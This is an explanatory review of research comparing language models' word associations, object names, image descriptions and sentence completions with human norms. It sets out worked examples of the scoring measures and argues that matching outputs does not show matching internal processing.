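# How closely language models' word choices match people's, and why matching outputs does not show matching processing

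## Language models, human word data and what is being compared

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to follow a given text, and it can write by picking from the likely ones. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Psychologists and linguists now give these models the same word tasks they give people, such as naming the first word that comes to mind, finishing a sentence, or rating how concrete or pleasant a word is. Some want a cheap supplement to human data, which are slow and expensive to collect. Others hope to learn how people store and choose words, or how closely a model's word use resembles its users'.

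In the Small World of Words, a large online collection of word associations, about a hundred English speakers responded to the word *beach*. Their most common first response was *sand*, which 47% of them wrote. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave the same cue a hundred times to each of three language models, all small by the standards of 2026. *Sand* was also Mistral's most common answer, at 49%, and it made up 31% of Llama's answers and 100% of Qwen's.

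Mistral came within two percentage points of the human share for *sand*. Qwen gave people's most common answer every time and never gave any of the other 29 words that people gave. Whether the people and the models arrived at *sand* in the same way is a separate question. Most of the people have walked on sand, while the models had only text to learn from. *Output match* is agreement between what a model and people produce on the same task, regardless of what happens inside either. *Internal processing* is the steps and representations by which a model or a brain gets from input to output.

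### How a language model produces a word

A model works on tokens, which are either common words or fragments of less common ones. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, illustrate this with the sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___". People's five most common completions were *hive*, *swarm*, *bee*, *nest* and *wasp*. The five likeliest next tokens in one model were *swarm*, *bee*, *h*, *was* and *colony*, where *was* is probably the start of *wasp* and *h* the start of *hive* (though it could equally be the start of *hornet*). About half of the human responses in their data correspond to a single token. For the rest, researchers need a rule for matching words to fragments, and Jacobs and Grobol use the first fragment.

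At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a longer string is a product, which Yao, Renwick and Barbosa (2022), in *WordTies*, write out in full:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If a model assigns *was* a probability of 0.05 after the bee sentence, and *p* a probability of 0.6 after *was*, the word *wasp* has a probability of 0.03.

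To generate text, the program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. This is sampling, and it is the reason why the same prompt can yield different words on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first gives each token a raw score s, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

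pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two words are in play, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 they move to about 67% and 33%, and at 0.5 to about 94% and 6%. High temperature makes the draw more uniform and low temperature concentrates it on the top word. Any count of how varied a model's answers are therefore depends on a number that the researcher chose. The *beach* figures come from a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities as they are.

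A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that modify them. It then uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute a probability for each possible next token. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) explains, in a glossary for psychologists, that words with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Older language models had one fixed vector for each word. In current models, the vector depends on the surrounding text, so *bank* has a different vector after *river* than after *savings*.

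Most current models are transformers, which use small components called attention heads to move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head assigns a weight to each earlier token and brings in information from those tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights. In the bee sentence, information about *bees* has to reach the blank at the end for the model to rate *swarm* as likely, and attention heads are the parts of a transformer that can carry it there. Each layer contains several heads, and a researcher can switch one off to see what changes.

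Developers set the numbers inside a model by training it, usually in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The usual explanation for how this could teach a model about meaning is the distributional hypothesis, which says that words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* cites the linguist J. R. Firth's version, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

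Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, often with learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards answers that human raters prefer. This matters for comparisons with people because a base model's probabilities estimate what comes next in ordinary documents, and later training shifts them away from those estimates. The models in the *beach* comparison had all received later training, while the model that completed the bee sentence was a base model. Lin advises researchers to test both kinds.

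Researchers can also get words from a model in two ways, by reading its probabilities directly or by giving it an instruction and collecting the answers. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, used a prompt that asks for the first three words the model associates with an input word. They ran it a hundred times for each cue, to parallel the hundred human participants. Their prompt includes a worked example with the input *sea* and the output *water, beach, sun*. Rodriguez and colleagues replicated this prompting procedure, so their prompt for the cue *beach* presumably included the same seaside example, which may have influenced the answers.

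Reading the probabilities avoids that problem but can produce fragments instead of whole words. When Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, many of the most likely tokens were fragments such as *un* and *ther*, and they went back to prompting. They concede that a prompt tests how a model handles the instruction as well as its associations.

### Where the human answers come from

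The human data come from norms, which are datasets of many people's answers to the same words, pictures or sentences. The English part of the Small World of Words covers more than 12,000 cue words, with a hundred participants for each. The sentence-completion norms that Jacobs and Grobol use have 3,085 unfinished sentences, with at least a hundred responses to each. Other norms collect ratings. In the concreteness norms that Rodriguez and colleagues use, more than 4,000 people rated a total of about 40,000 words on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

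None of these tasks has a correct answer. A hundred people gave 30 different first responses to *beach*, and those who wrote something other than *sand* were not wrong. A model's answers are therefore compared with a distribution, meaning the list of human answers and the share of people who gave each. *Brands, networks, communities* points out that association data combine responses from hundreds or thousands of people and never describe one individual. Anyone scoring a model has to decide whether it stands in for one person or the whole group. To stand in for one person, it only needs to give a common answer, but to stand in for the group, a hundred runs should also reproduce the spread of answers, including the rare ones. Qwen does perfectly on *beach* by the first standard and badly by the second.

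Norms also depend on who responded and when. Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026), in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, collected responses between 2012 and 2025, mostly from unpaid volunteers who had heard about the project through newspapers, radio, public transport advertising or lectures. About 71% of the participants were women. Of those who gave their education, 65% had a higher-education degree, compared with 33% of people over 15 in Germany. Older norms can come from an even narrower group. *Comparing child word associations to adult associative norms* describes the Edinburgh Associative Thesaurus as a common source for research on infants, but its responses came from British 17- to 22-year-olds between 1968 and 1971. If a model's word choices differ from such a dataset, they may differ from those of one generation of students and not from those of people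 in general.

Aeschbach and colleagues also cleaned the answers. They corrected most misspellings with a dictionary and Wikipedia, and used a language model for the last 3% or so. The model's corrections were right in 66% of test cases. The researchers kept the raw responses, so others can undo the changes. Still, a dataset of human answers collected today may have been prepared with a model's help.

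Norms of every kind reflect people's sensibilities about words, including their sense of which word fits, what a word feels like and what it brings to mind. Sentence completion draws mainly on fit, and free association on what comes to mind. Ratings cover both emotional and bodily feeling. For the bodily kind, *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* measures how strongly English words, in context, evoke the senses and bodily action. These sensibilities vary from person to person. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, point to personal experience, emotion and thinking style as reasons a person's associations can be hard to predict.

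### What a correlation measures

Most comparisons produce a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how well two sets of values go together. At 1 they rise together perfectly, at 0 there is no such tendency, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. The two common versions are Pearson correlation, which measures how nearly the pairs of values fall on a straight line, and rank correlation (usually Spearman's), which uses only the order of the values and measures how closely the two orders agree.

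Suppose people complete five sentences with a certain word 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, and a model gives those five words probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 90%. Both put the words in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only about 0.73, because the last point lies far from the line through the other four. Jacobs and Grobol report both correlations. They include the rank correlation because human and model probabilities are both lopsided, with a few common answers and many rare ones.

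Neither version changes if a model's probabilities are all off by the same factor. If the model always gave exactly half the human percentage, both correlations would be 1, even though every probability would be wrong. A moderate correlation can also sound better than it is. With a Pearson correlation of 0.5, a straight-line prediction from one set of values accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other. Two groups of people don't agree perfectly either, so the fair comparison for a model is the correlation between two human groups, where someone has measured it.

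### Words people produce, prefer and judge

"Human-like word choice" can mean three things, and a model may do well on one and poorly on another.

The words people produce are the ones they come up with themselves when they name a picture, give a word association, finish a sentence or write. The words people prefer to read are the ones they like in other people's writing. Raters in learning from human feedback provide evidence of these preferences, but they score whole answers, so a high score does not show which words they liked. Judgements about words are people's ratings of words a researcher has chosen. Hardly anyone shown *beach* would produce *littoral*, but people can rate how familiar it is, and a reader may enjoy it in a travel essay or find it pompous.

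Pretraining text consists largely of words that people produced, but they wrote for an audience and often revised their work. Writing this way differs from typing the first word that comes to mind. Training on human preferences aims at text that raters like to read. Neither stage directly aims at ratings of single words. When researchers want a judgement from a model, they generally put the rating question in a prompt much like the one people receive. In *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*, Brysbaert and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rate the familiarity of more than 400,000 words and phrases from 1 to 7. A rating such as "6" is a token that the model generated because it was probable at that point in the text.

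All of these comparisons measure how closely a model's output matches people's. Abramski and colleagues contrast them with an older approach, in which researchers took associations directly from a model's vectors. *From Associations to Activations (2026)* combines the two by comparing a model's association answers with the vectors in its layers. Xiao and colleagues state that human-like output does not show whether the processes behind it resemble human comprehension. Psychologists face the same problem with people, because an association norm records the word someone typed but not how they arrived at it. To study that, they have to time people's responses or record their brain activity.

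## Naming, describing and free association

The most direct test of a model's word choice is to give people and the model the same cue word or picture, collect many answers from both, and compare the two lists. Single-word answers suit this test because a researcher can count how often each word occurs and, apart from standardizing spelling and plurals, does not have to decide which answers are close enough to count as the same. The researcher still has to choose how to turn the two lists of counts into one score. This choice matters a great deal because a model can look better than a human on one reasonable score and poor on another.

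### Two scores for the same answers

One option is to ask how often two answers coincide. If we draw one answer at random from the people and one from the model, the chance that they are the same word is

C = Σ p(w) × q(w)

where p(w) is the share of people who gave the word w, q(w) is the model's share, and the sum runs over all words. Another option is Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two whole distributions are. It first averages them into a mixture, m(w) = ½p(w) + ½q(w), and then compares each side with the mixture:

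JSD = ½ Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / m(w)] + ½ Σ q(w) log₂ [q(w) / m(w)]

A word with zero probability in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The result is 0 bits when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no word in common.

The cue *beach* from Rodriguez and colleagues shows how differently the two scores behave. Since 47% of people answered *sand* and Qwen always did, Qwen matches a randomly chosen person 47% of the time. Two people both say *sand* with a probability of 0.47², or about 0.22. If the other 53% of answers fall evenly on the remaining 29 words, each word has a share of about 1.8%, and two people coincide on one of them with a probability of about 0.01. That makes 23% in total. (The real answers are unlikely to fall so evenly, which would raise the figure, but with a hundred people and 30 words it cannot exceed about 29%.)

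Qwen agrees with people about twice as often as people agree with each other. A model that perfectly reproduced the distribution of people's answers would match a random person only 23% of the time, and so would score about half as high as Qwen. A model therefore scores higher on this measure if it repeats people's most common word instead of varying its answers as people do.

Jensen-Shannon divergence does reflect the missing variety. *Sand* has a share of 73.5% in the mixture. The human sum is 0.47 × log₂(0.47/0.735) + 0.53 × log₂ 2, or about 0.23, and the model's sum is log₂(1/0.735), or about 0.44. The divergence is the average of the two, 0.34 bits. It doesn't depend on how the other 53% of human answers are divided among words, because Qwen never gives any of those words. A perfect copy would score 0, but under the even-spread assumption, two new groups of a hundred people would differ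 by about 0.13 bits by chance.

Mistral's 49% for *sand* looks almost perfect by comparison, and its chance of matching a random person is between 23% and 24%, about the same as another person's. But matching people on the top word doesn't show whether the rest of the list is like theirs, and Mistral's divergence depends on its other 16 words. On the same assumption, the divergence would be about 0.14 bits at best, if people had also given all of those words, and about 0.52 bits, worse than Qwen's, if they had given none.

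### Three models on 490 cues

*Beach* is one of 490 cues that Rodriguez and colleagues used. They sampled 500 of the 12,282 cues in the English Small World of Words and removed ten during data cleaning. They gave each model each cue a hundred times at each of four temperatures (0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2). Each answer had three words, and they analyzed only the first, which they took as the most immediate association. The sample seems representative, since people gave an average of 38.4 different first answers per cue in the sample and 38.6 in the full dataset.

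In all four sets of answers, from people and the three models, rare cues tended to draw more common words and very common cues drew rarer ones. Abstract cues drew answers that were more concrete than the cue. With the models at a temperature of 1, Qwen's answers were on average between four and five times as frequent in Wikipedia as the cues, while people's were about as frequent as the cues. But the type of respondent explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratio of answer frequency to cue frequency. The analysis counted each pair of cue and answer once, however many people gave it, so people's rare answers had as much weight as common ones like *sand*. Qwen gave hardly any rare answers, which may account for part of the difference.

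They then measured variability, the number of different answers to a cue, and typicality, which is how common the model's answers are among people. The strength S of an answer r to a cue c is the share of people who gave it. Strengths are hard to compare across cues, because some cues have one dominant answer and others have dozens of weak ones. So the researchers standardised them:

SS(c, r) = [S(c, r) − mean of S(c)] / standard deviation of S(c)

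The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the distinct answers that people gave to that cue. A model's typicality is the average SS of all its answers, including repeats. A word that no person gave has a strength of 0.

For *beach*, the mean strength is 1/30, or 3.3%. With the even spread assumed above, the standard deviation is about 8.1 percentage points, so *sand* scores (47 − 3.3) / 8.1, or about 5.4. The other human words score about −0.2 each, and a word nobody gave scores −0.4. People average about 2.4 on this cue, and Qwen averages 5.4. A model can therefore exceed the human typicality score by repeating people's most common answer, as it can with the coincidence score. The human average over all 490 cues is 1.67, and a model that answered like the group would score about the same.

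| Model | Measure | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Different answers per cue | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| Mistral | Typicality | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Llama | Different answers per cue | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Llama | Typicality | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | Different answers per cue | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen | Typicality | 2.60 | 2.56 | 2.52 | 2.47 |
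| People | Different answers per cue | – | 38.4 | – | – |
| People | Typicality | – | 1.67 | – | – |

(Temperature does not apply to people, whose values stand in the column for 1 only for ease of comparison.)

At a temperature of 1, Mistral and Llama give answers about as typical as people's, but far fewer different ones. Qwen's answers are more typical than people's and hardly vary, with never more than four different answers to a cue. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that Qwen resembles a single prototypical speaker, who gives whatever answer most people would give, more than a group of speakers.

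That description needs two qualifications. First, the norms contain one answer from each of a hundred people, so they don't show how often one person would repeat *sand* if asked a hundred times. Perhaps most people would repeat themselves a good deal, in which case Qwen's repetition would be unusual for a group but not for an individual. Qwen's answers are, however, much more typical than the average person's. Real people often give an answer that few others share, so a prototypical speaker would be unusual among them. Second, Qwen did not answer like a prototypical speaker on every cue. Its typicality varied more than three times as much from cue to cue as people's did, and for some cues it kept giving words that few or no people gave.

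The researchers suggest that larger models are more uniform, since Qwen has 32 billion adjustable numbers and the other two have 7 and 8 billion. But three models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences, and these three come from different developers and differ in their training data and later training.

### Why raising the temperature did not help

Raising the temperature is the obvious remedy for answers that are too uniform, and it did increase variability, at least in Mistral and Llama. At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave 33.8 different answers per cue, close to people's 38.4, and across all cues it used 9,749 different words, more than people's 9,175. But its typicality fell to 0.63. When each different answer was counted once, its typicality was −0.34, meaning that the average word on its list was less common among people than the average word on theirs. Qwen's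 answers barely changed, presumably because its top answer was so much more probable than the others that it still dominated at a temperature of 2.

The mathematics makes this outcome likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that changing the temperature over whole answers cannot change how the model ranks them or give probability to an answer that had none. Suppose people answer a cue with *sand* 50% of the time, *sea* 30% and *sun* 20%, while a model's probabilities are 90% for *sand*, 8% for *sun* and 2% for *sea*. At a temperature of about 4.3, the model's probabilities become 50%, 29% and 21%. Two answers drawn from the model now match 38% of the time, as often as two people's do, but the model still ranks *sun* above *sea*, and no temperature will reverse that order. When the list has thousands of words, raising the temperature adds probability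 to every unlikely word that the model ranks too high, along with the words people would use.

(The proof applies directly to answers of one token. For longer words, the usual setting acts on each fragment separately, and the order of whole words can shift a little.)

Temperature also has to suit the question. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) compared a Llama model's answers with human answer distributions using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The average distance was 0.22 for the unadjusted model, 0.17 with the best single temperature for all questions, and 0.11 with a separate temperature for each question. Separate temperatures are of little practical use because choosing them requires already knowing how people answered. Further training on human answer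 distributions reduced the distance to 0.13 on questions outside that training. If the same holds for word associations, the models' lack of human-like variety results from how developers train them, not from a fixed limit of the technique.

### Associations to thousands of cues

For the LLM World of Words, Abramski and colleagues gave the cues from the Small World of Words to Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and collected more than three million responses from each model. After cleaning, 11,545 cues remained. People had given 116,640 different responses to these cues, while Llama 3 gave 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku 15,275. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the temperature was not reported and was probably not 1. The differences between the models may therefore reflect their settings as much as their vocabularies.

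Llama 3's total is close to the human one, but the totals don't show whether the words are the same. Abramski and colleagues turned the responses into networks that link each cue to its responses. They then removed responses missing from WordNet, a large lexical database, and links that only one person or one run had produced. This left 38,987 words in Llama 3's network and 24,308 in the human one. Almost half of the words in Llama 3's network did not occur in the human one. Among the words that each model's network shared with the human one, 69% of the human links were missing from Mistral's network, 70% from Llama 3's and 84% from Haiku's. Some of the human links would also be missing from a second group of people's network, and without knowing what share, it is hard to judge how bad 69% is.

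Some of the models' extra words are plainly artefacts. Mistral often answered *input*, *output* or *association*, words from the task and its prompt. *Input* is a sensible answer to *feedback* but not to *monkey*, and the researchers found no systematic way to remove the artefacts. People also produced strange entries, such as a note that they had pressed the enter key by accident. If variety is measured by counting different answers, all of these entries add to it.

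The researchers tested whether the networks were psychologically meaningful by simulating priming, in which people recognise a word such as *nurse* faster after *doctor* than after an unrelated word. They activated a word in the network, let the activation spread along the links, and measured how much reached the target word. The test used 50 targets, each with one related and one unrelated starting word. In all four networks, more activation went with faster recognition by people (correlations with reaction time were between −0.61 and −0.66). The correlation was strongest for Haiku, even though its network lacked most of the human links. This suggests that the test is easy. For example, it compares *cauliflower* with *metric* as a lead-in to *broccoli*, and a network needs very little detail to tell those apart.

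Xiao and colleagues ran a larger test with larger models. They gave GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 more than a million trials each, covering 12,281 cues. Each trial copied one by a native English speaker in the human data, and the prompt described that speaker, including age, gender, education and location. The researchers then counted how often each word appeared as an answer to any cue. Counts from the models were worse than counts from people at predicting how quickly people recognise words and read them aloud. This difference had not shown up in the test with 50 targets.

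The researchers measured variety with entropy, H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and grows as answers spread out. Each extra bit is equivalent to doubling the number of equally likely answers. Both models' entropy was about 2.9 bits below people's, equivalent to roughly a seventh as many equally likely answers. Including descriptions of people in the prompts did not restore the missing variety or reproduce all the differences between groups. For example, people with a bachelor's degree gave more varied answers than people with a master's degree, but neither model showed this difference. The researchers leave open whether the models cannot represent such differences or whether a few facts about a person are not enough to elicit them.

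They also report a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 11.09 for GPT-4o and 12.46 for Llama. This measure compares the human distribution directly with the model's instead of with a mixture of the two. It is infinite whenever people gave a word that the model never gave, so a finite value depends on how one treats those missing words. The ranking of the two models is more informative than the size of either number.

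GPT-4o did much better on semantic relatedness. Xiao and colleagues followed random paths through each association network to calculate how closely two words are connected, then compared the results with people's ratings of word similarity. The scores from GPT-4o's network agreed with the ratings about as well as those from the human network on all three sets of ratings, while Llama's did so on one. Two words can evidently be close in both networks even when the direct links around them differ. GPT-4o may therefore be usable for finding out which words belong together, but not for finding out what a hundred people would say.

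*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that human and model association networks shared fewer than half of their words. The human associations predicted independent ratings of words better than the models' did on all four dimensions tested, although the models' associations did contain relevant information. *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (Song et al., 2025) compared prompted language models with several kinds of word vectors and concluded that none yet reproduces human norms successfully.

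### Emotional words and unexpected answers

Vintar and Javoršek compared models' word associations with people's in Slovene, using the 20 most positive and 20 most negative words that had human norms. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and GaMS-9B, a model adapted to Slovene, for three associations per word. Claude's answers overlapped with people's by 23%, Llama's by 18% and GaMS's by 14%. Overlap between people is typically below 40%, so Claude's overlap was a little over half that upper figure. With 120 answers per model, Claude's score amounts to 28 matching words and GaMS's to 17, which is weak evidence for ranking the models.

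Some of the human answers depend on a rhyme, a memory or a joke. For *truth*, someone wrote "no diaper", which rhymes with it in Slovene and gave the paper its title. One person answered *mom* with a granny baking strudel, and another answered *shot* with Sarajevo, probably because of the siege. Not every answer is deep, and one person responded to *death* by asking why bananas are yellow. For *dangerous*, the models listed near-synonyms such as *risky* and *hazardous*, while people offered *man* and *dog*. A model can get better at giving common answers without ever producing associations like these.

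The researchers also scored how pleasant each answer was, from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Answers to negative cues averaged 0.37 for people and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the models. Answers to positive cues averaged 0.78 for Claude and Llama, 0.73 for people and 0.71 for GaMS. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that the models exaggerate the feeling of the cue partly because they almost never answer with an opposite. People often do, and answers such as *victory* to *defeat* pull the human average towards the middle. If this is right, the exaggeration comes mostly from the kinds of association the models make, and need not mean that they treat *defeat* as a more negative word than people do.

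They link the exaggeration to an earlier finding that Mistral's associations to *man* and *woman* were more overtly stereotyped than people's. The evidence is mixed. Abramski and colleagues measured gender stereotypes in their networks and found that Mistral's effects were less than half as large as people's for both female and male stereotypes. Llama 3's effects were slightly larger than people's for male stereotypes and much smaller for female ones. Looking at the answers to two cues is a different test from tracing links through a whole network, and neither result shows that models amplify stereotypes in general.

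Nearly all of these association results come from models from 2023 to early 2025, and the most detailed study used small, open ones. Few studies have compared newer models' associations with people's. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) compared GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.1 and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 with human data, but it used chains of 20 words, each associated only with the one before, to score creativity. Six chains per starting word and model can show how far a model's words move from the starting word, but not whether it produces *sand* as often as people do. These studies therefore don't establish whether current models' associations are as uniform as Qwen's.

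### Naming objects

Naming a pictured object is more constrained than responding to a cue word, because the name has to fit what the speaker sees, but people still choose different names. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle, 2024) used ManyNames, a dataset in which about 35 people named each of 25,000 objects in photographs. More than 90% of the objects received more than one name, with an average of 5.7. Most people called one piece of furniture a *chair*, about 30% called it a *sofa*, and the rest called it a *couch* or an *armchair*.

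The researchers showed 2,100 of these objects to three models that accept images, FROMAGe, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, and kept ten answers per object from each. They scored the match with an inverted Jensen-Shannon divergence, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no names in common. LLaVA scored highest, at around 0.5. Ten answers can't reproduce all the names 35 people gave, so even a perfect imitation would have scored below 1.

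The same models did worse where the right word depended on counting. People looked at scenes of animals and objects and chose from nine expressions, such as *few*, *some* and *most*, to say how many were animals. The models' choices barely correlated with theirs. LLaVA tended to choose *some* whatever the picture contained, FROMAGe favoured *many*, and BLIP-2 often chose *none* or *all*. Testoni and colleagues suspect that the models could not count. A poor match in naming can therefore have more to do with misjudging the picture than with word preferences. These models are now old, so the result is more of historical interest than a guide to current ones.

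In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), people and two models, GPT-4o mini and an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, gave objects, concepts and emotions that ambiguous pictures brought to mind. People's answers were more varied, as measured by entropy, than the models' in all five social domains tested. The models' answers also varied less than people's when the models were asked to predict what a group of people would say. The models' low variety therefore occurs with pictures as well as written cues, though both models are small.

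### Describing whole scenes

Counting identical answers doesn't work for whole descriptions, because two people almost never write the same sentence. In *Surprisal reveals diversity gaps in image captioning*, Ilinykh and Dobnik (2025) instead used surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. They took 5,000 images with five human descriptions each and had each of five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3) write one description per image. They calculated the average surprisal of the words in each description, then measured how much the five averages varied among the people and among the models. The model figure therefore reflects variation between different models, not between repeated runs of one model.

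Calculating surprisal requires a second language model to supply the probabilities, and the result depended on which one the researchers used. They first used a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it, trained on human and machine descriptions of the other images. When the five models always chose their most likely next token, the variance was 5.20 for the human descriptions and 2.17 for the models'. When the models sampled from their more likely tokens instead, the figures were 5.03 and 4.08, so most of the gap had come from how the researchers generated the text. They then scored the same descriptions with GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, and the order reversed, with a variance of 1.57 for people and 2.02 for the models using the most likely tokens. The models' variance was also higher than people's with sampling.

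Ilinykh and Dobnik attribute this to human captions being short and formulaic, so that a model of general English scores them as uniform, while a model of captions detects differences within the genre. Length probably matters too. The models' descriptions averaged about 39 words and the human ones about 10, although both groups received the same instructions. This was partly because the researchers required at least 50 tokens from Qwen. An average over 39 words fluctuates less than an average over 10, so short descriptions would differ more on this measure even if their words were no more surprising. Once the researchers corrected for length, people and models used a similar range of words. The study gives good reason to distrust any claim about descriptive variety that rests on one scorer. Whether models' longer texts resemble each other more than people's do is a separate question.

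The broadest comparison so far is a conference poster from May, *Humans vs. AI* (Stadhard, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected descriptions of 40 images from people and from 15 AI systems on 15 tasks, covering general knowledge, possible actions, sensory experience, feelings and mental simulation (for instance, predicting what a scene will look like later). They converted each description into a vector and measured the cosine distance between human and machine versions, where 0 means the same direction. The average distance was 0.21 for closed systems and 0.28 for openly available ones.

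The AI systems again wrote about twice as much as people, 28.3 words against 14.4. People's descriptions had a higher proportion of different words, 0.89 against 0.84, but longer texts repeat common words more often, so length may explain some of that. The systems came closest to people on general knowledge about a scene, with a distance of 0.22, followed by questions about feelings at 0.23. They were furthest from people on questions about what a person could do in the scene, at 0.29. The researchers had not expected this, because people are very good at seeing what actions a place allows. They suggest that people may therefore mention these actions only briefly, which would leave little text about them for a model to learn from. The idea is plausible, but they did not test it in the poster. The abstract also gives no distance between two people's descriptions, so it is unclear whether 0.21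 is a wide gap or about what two people would show.

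## Predicting the next word and the effort of reading it

People have less freedom when finishing a sentence than in free association, because the word has to fit the grammar and meaning of what came before. Psychologists call this the cloze task, and it is the human task closest to what a language model does at every step. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) gives an example from a set of 216 sentence triplets, each of which puts the same word after three different openings. *Glasses* is easy to guess after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", harder after "She looks very different when she has to wear", and very hard after "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". Across the whole set, people supplied the intended word about 91% of the time after the easiest openings, 20% after the harder ones and 1% after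 the hardest.

The model's counterpart to a cloze probability is the probability it gives the same word after the same opening, which is awkward to obtain when the model splits the word into several tokens. Jacobs and Grobol's first-fragment rule favours the model, because a first fragment can never be less probable than the whole word. In the earlier example, *was* had a probability of 0.05 after the bee sentence, but *wasp* only 0.03. Multiplying the fragments' probabilities is stricter but can still overstate a word's probability. If a model splits *carpet* into *car* and *pet*, the probability of *car* includes the cases in which the word is *carpet*. Nair and Oh correct for this by including the probability that a space follows.

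The human figures have a different weakness. A hundred people can't reveal a probability much below 1%, and a word that nobody happened to supply has a cloze probability of zero, even if the next person would have written it. Nair and Oh get rid of the zeros with a formula that adds one to every count:

P(w) = (C(w) + 1) / (N + V)

Here C(w) is the number of people who supplied the word, N is the total number of answers, and V is a constant the researcher chooses (here, 200). With 40 answers, a word nobody supplied gets 1/240, or about 0.4%, and a word everyone supplied gets 41/240, or about 17%. These are poor estimates of how often people would say the words, but they keep the words in the right order.

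### How closely Pythia matches people's completions

Jacobs and Grobol compared people's answers to the 3,085 sentence openings with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of base models from 2023. The versions they tested have between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The best match came from a version of the largest model trained on text with duplicates removed. Its probabilities had a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with people's, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation.

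For words that 75% of people supplied, the model's average probability was only about 0.25. The first-fragment rule can only overstate the model's probabilities, so the real shortfall is at least that large. The probabilities were about right for words supplied by almost no one or by everyone, and too low in between. This is partly because the model gave some probability to words that no one wrote, but most of the pattern remained when the researchers considered only the words people had supplied and rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to 1.

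Part of the gap may come from the cloze task. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that people may not choose words in proportion to how strongly the words come to mind. Suppose everyone considers *hive* 40% likely and *swarm* 30% likely, and writes down the more likely one. The cloze probability of *hive* is then 100%, although nobody was that sure of it. A model that gave *hive* 40% would be far from the cloze probability even though it matched each person's expectation exactly.

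Larger models generally matched the ranking of people's completions better. They also relied less on short word sequences. The researchers measured this with a 5-gram score, which estimates how likely a word is from the four words before it, using counts from Wikipedia. The correlation between the model's ranking and the 5-gram ranking was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion one. People's completions had a correlation of only 0.18 with the 5-gram scores, so relying less on short sequences could bring a model closer to people.

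Jacobs and Grobol also argue that larger models are closer to people in meaning, but the evidence for this is weaker. They used a variant of representational similarity analysis, which checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of items as alike, to compare each word's 20 nearest neighbours among human and model completions. The overlap was 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter model and 49.8% for one forty times its size. All these models are small and old by 2026 standards, and none was trained with human feedback, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

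### Surprisal and the effort of reading

People complete sentences at leisure, but they read several words a second. To link a word's predictability with the effort of reading it, researchers use its surprisal, here measured in bits:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If 75% of people supplied a word in a cloze test, its surprisal is −log₂ 0.75, or 0.42 bits. Pythia's probability of 0.25 for the same word gives 2 bits, nearly five times as much. When a model splits a word into fragments, the fragments' surprisals add up to the word's. *Wasp*, split into *was* and *p*, has a surprisal of 4.32 + 0.74 = 5.06 bits.

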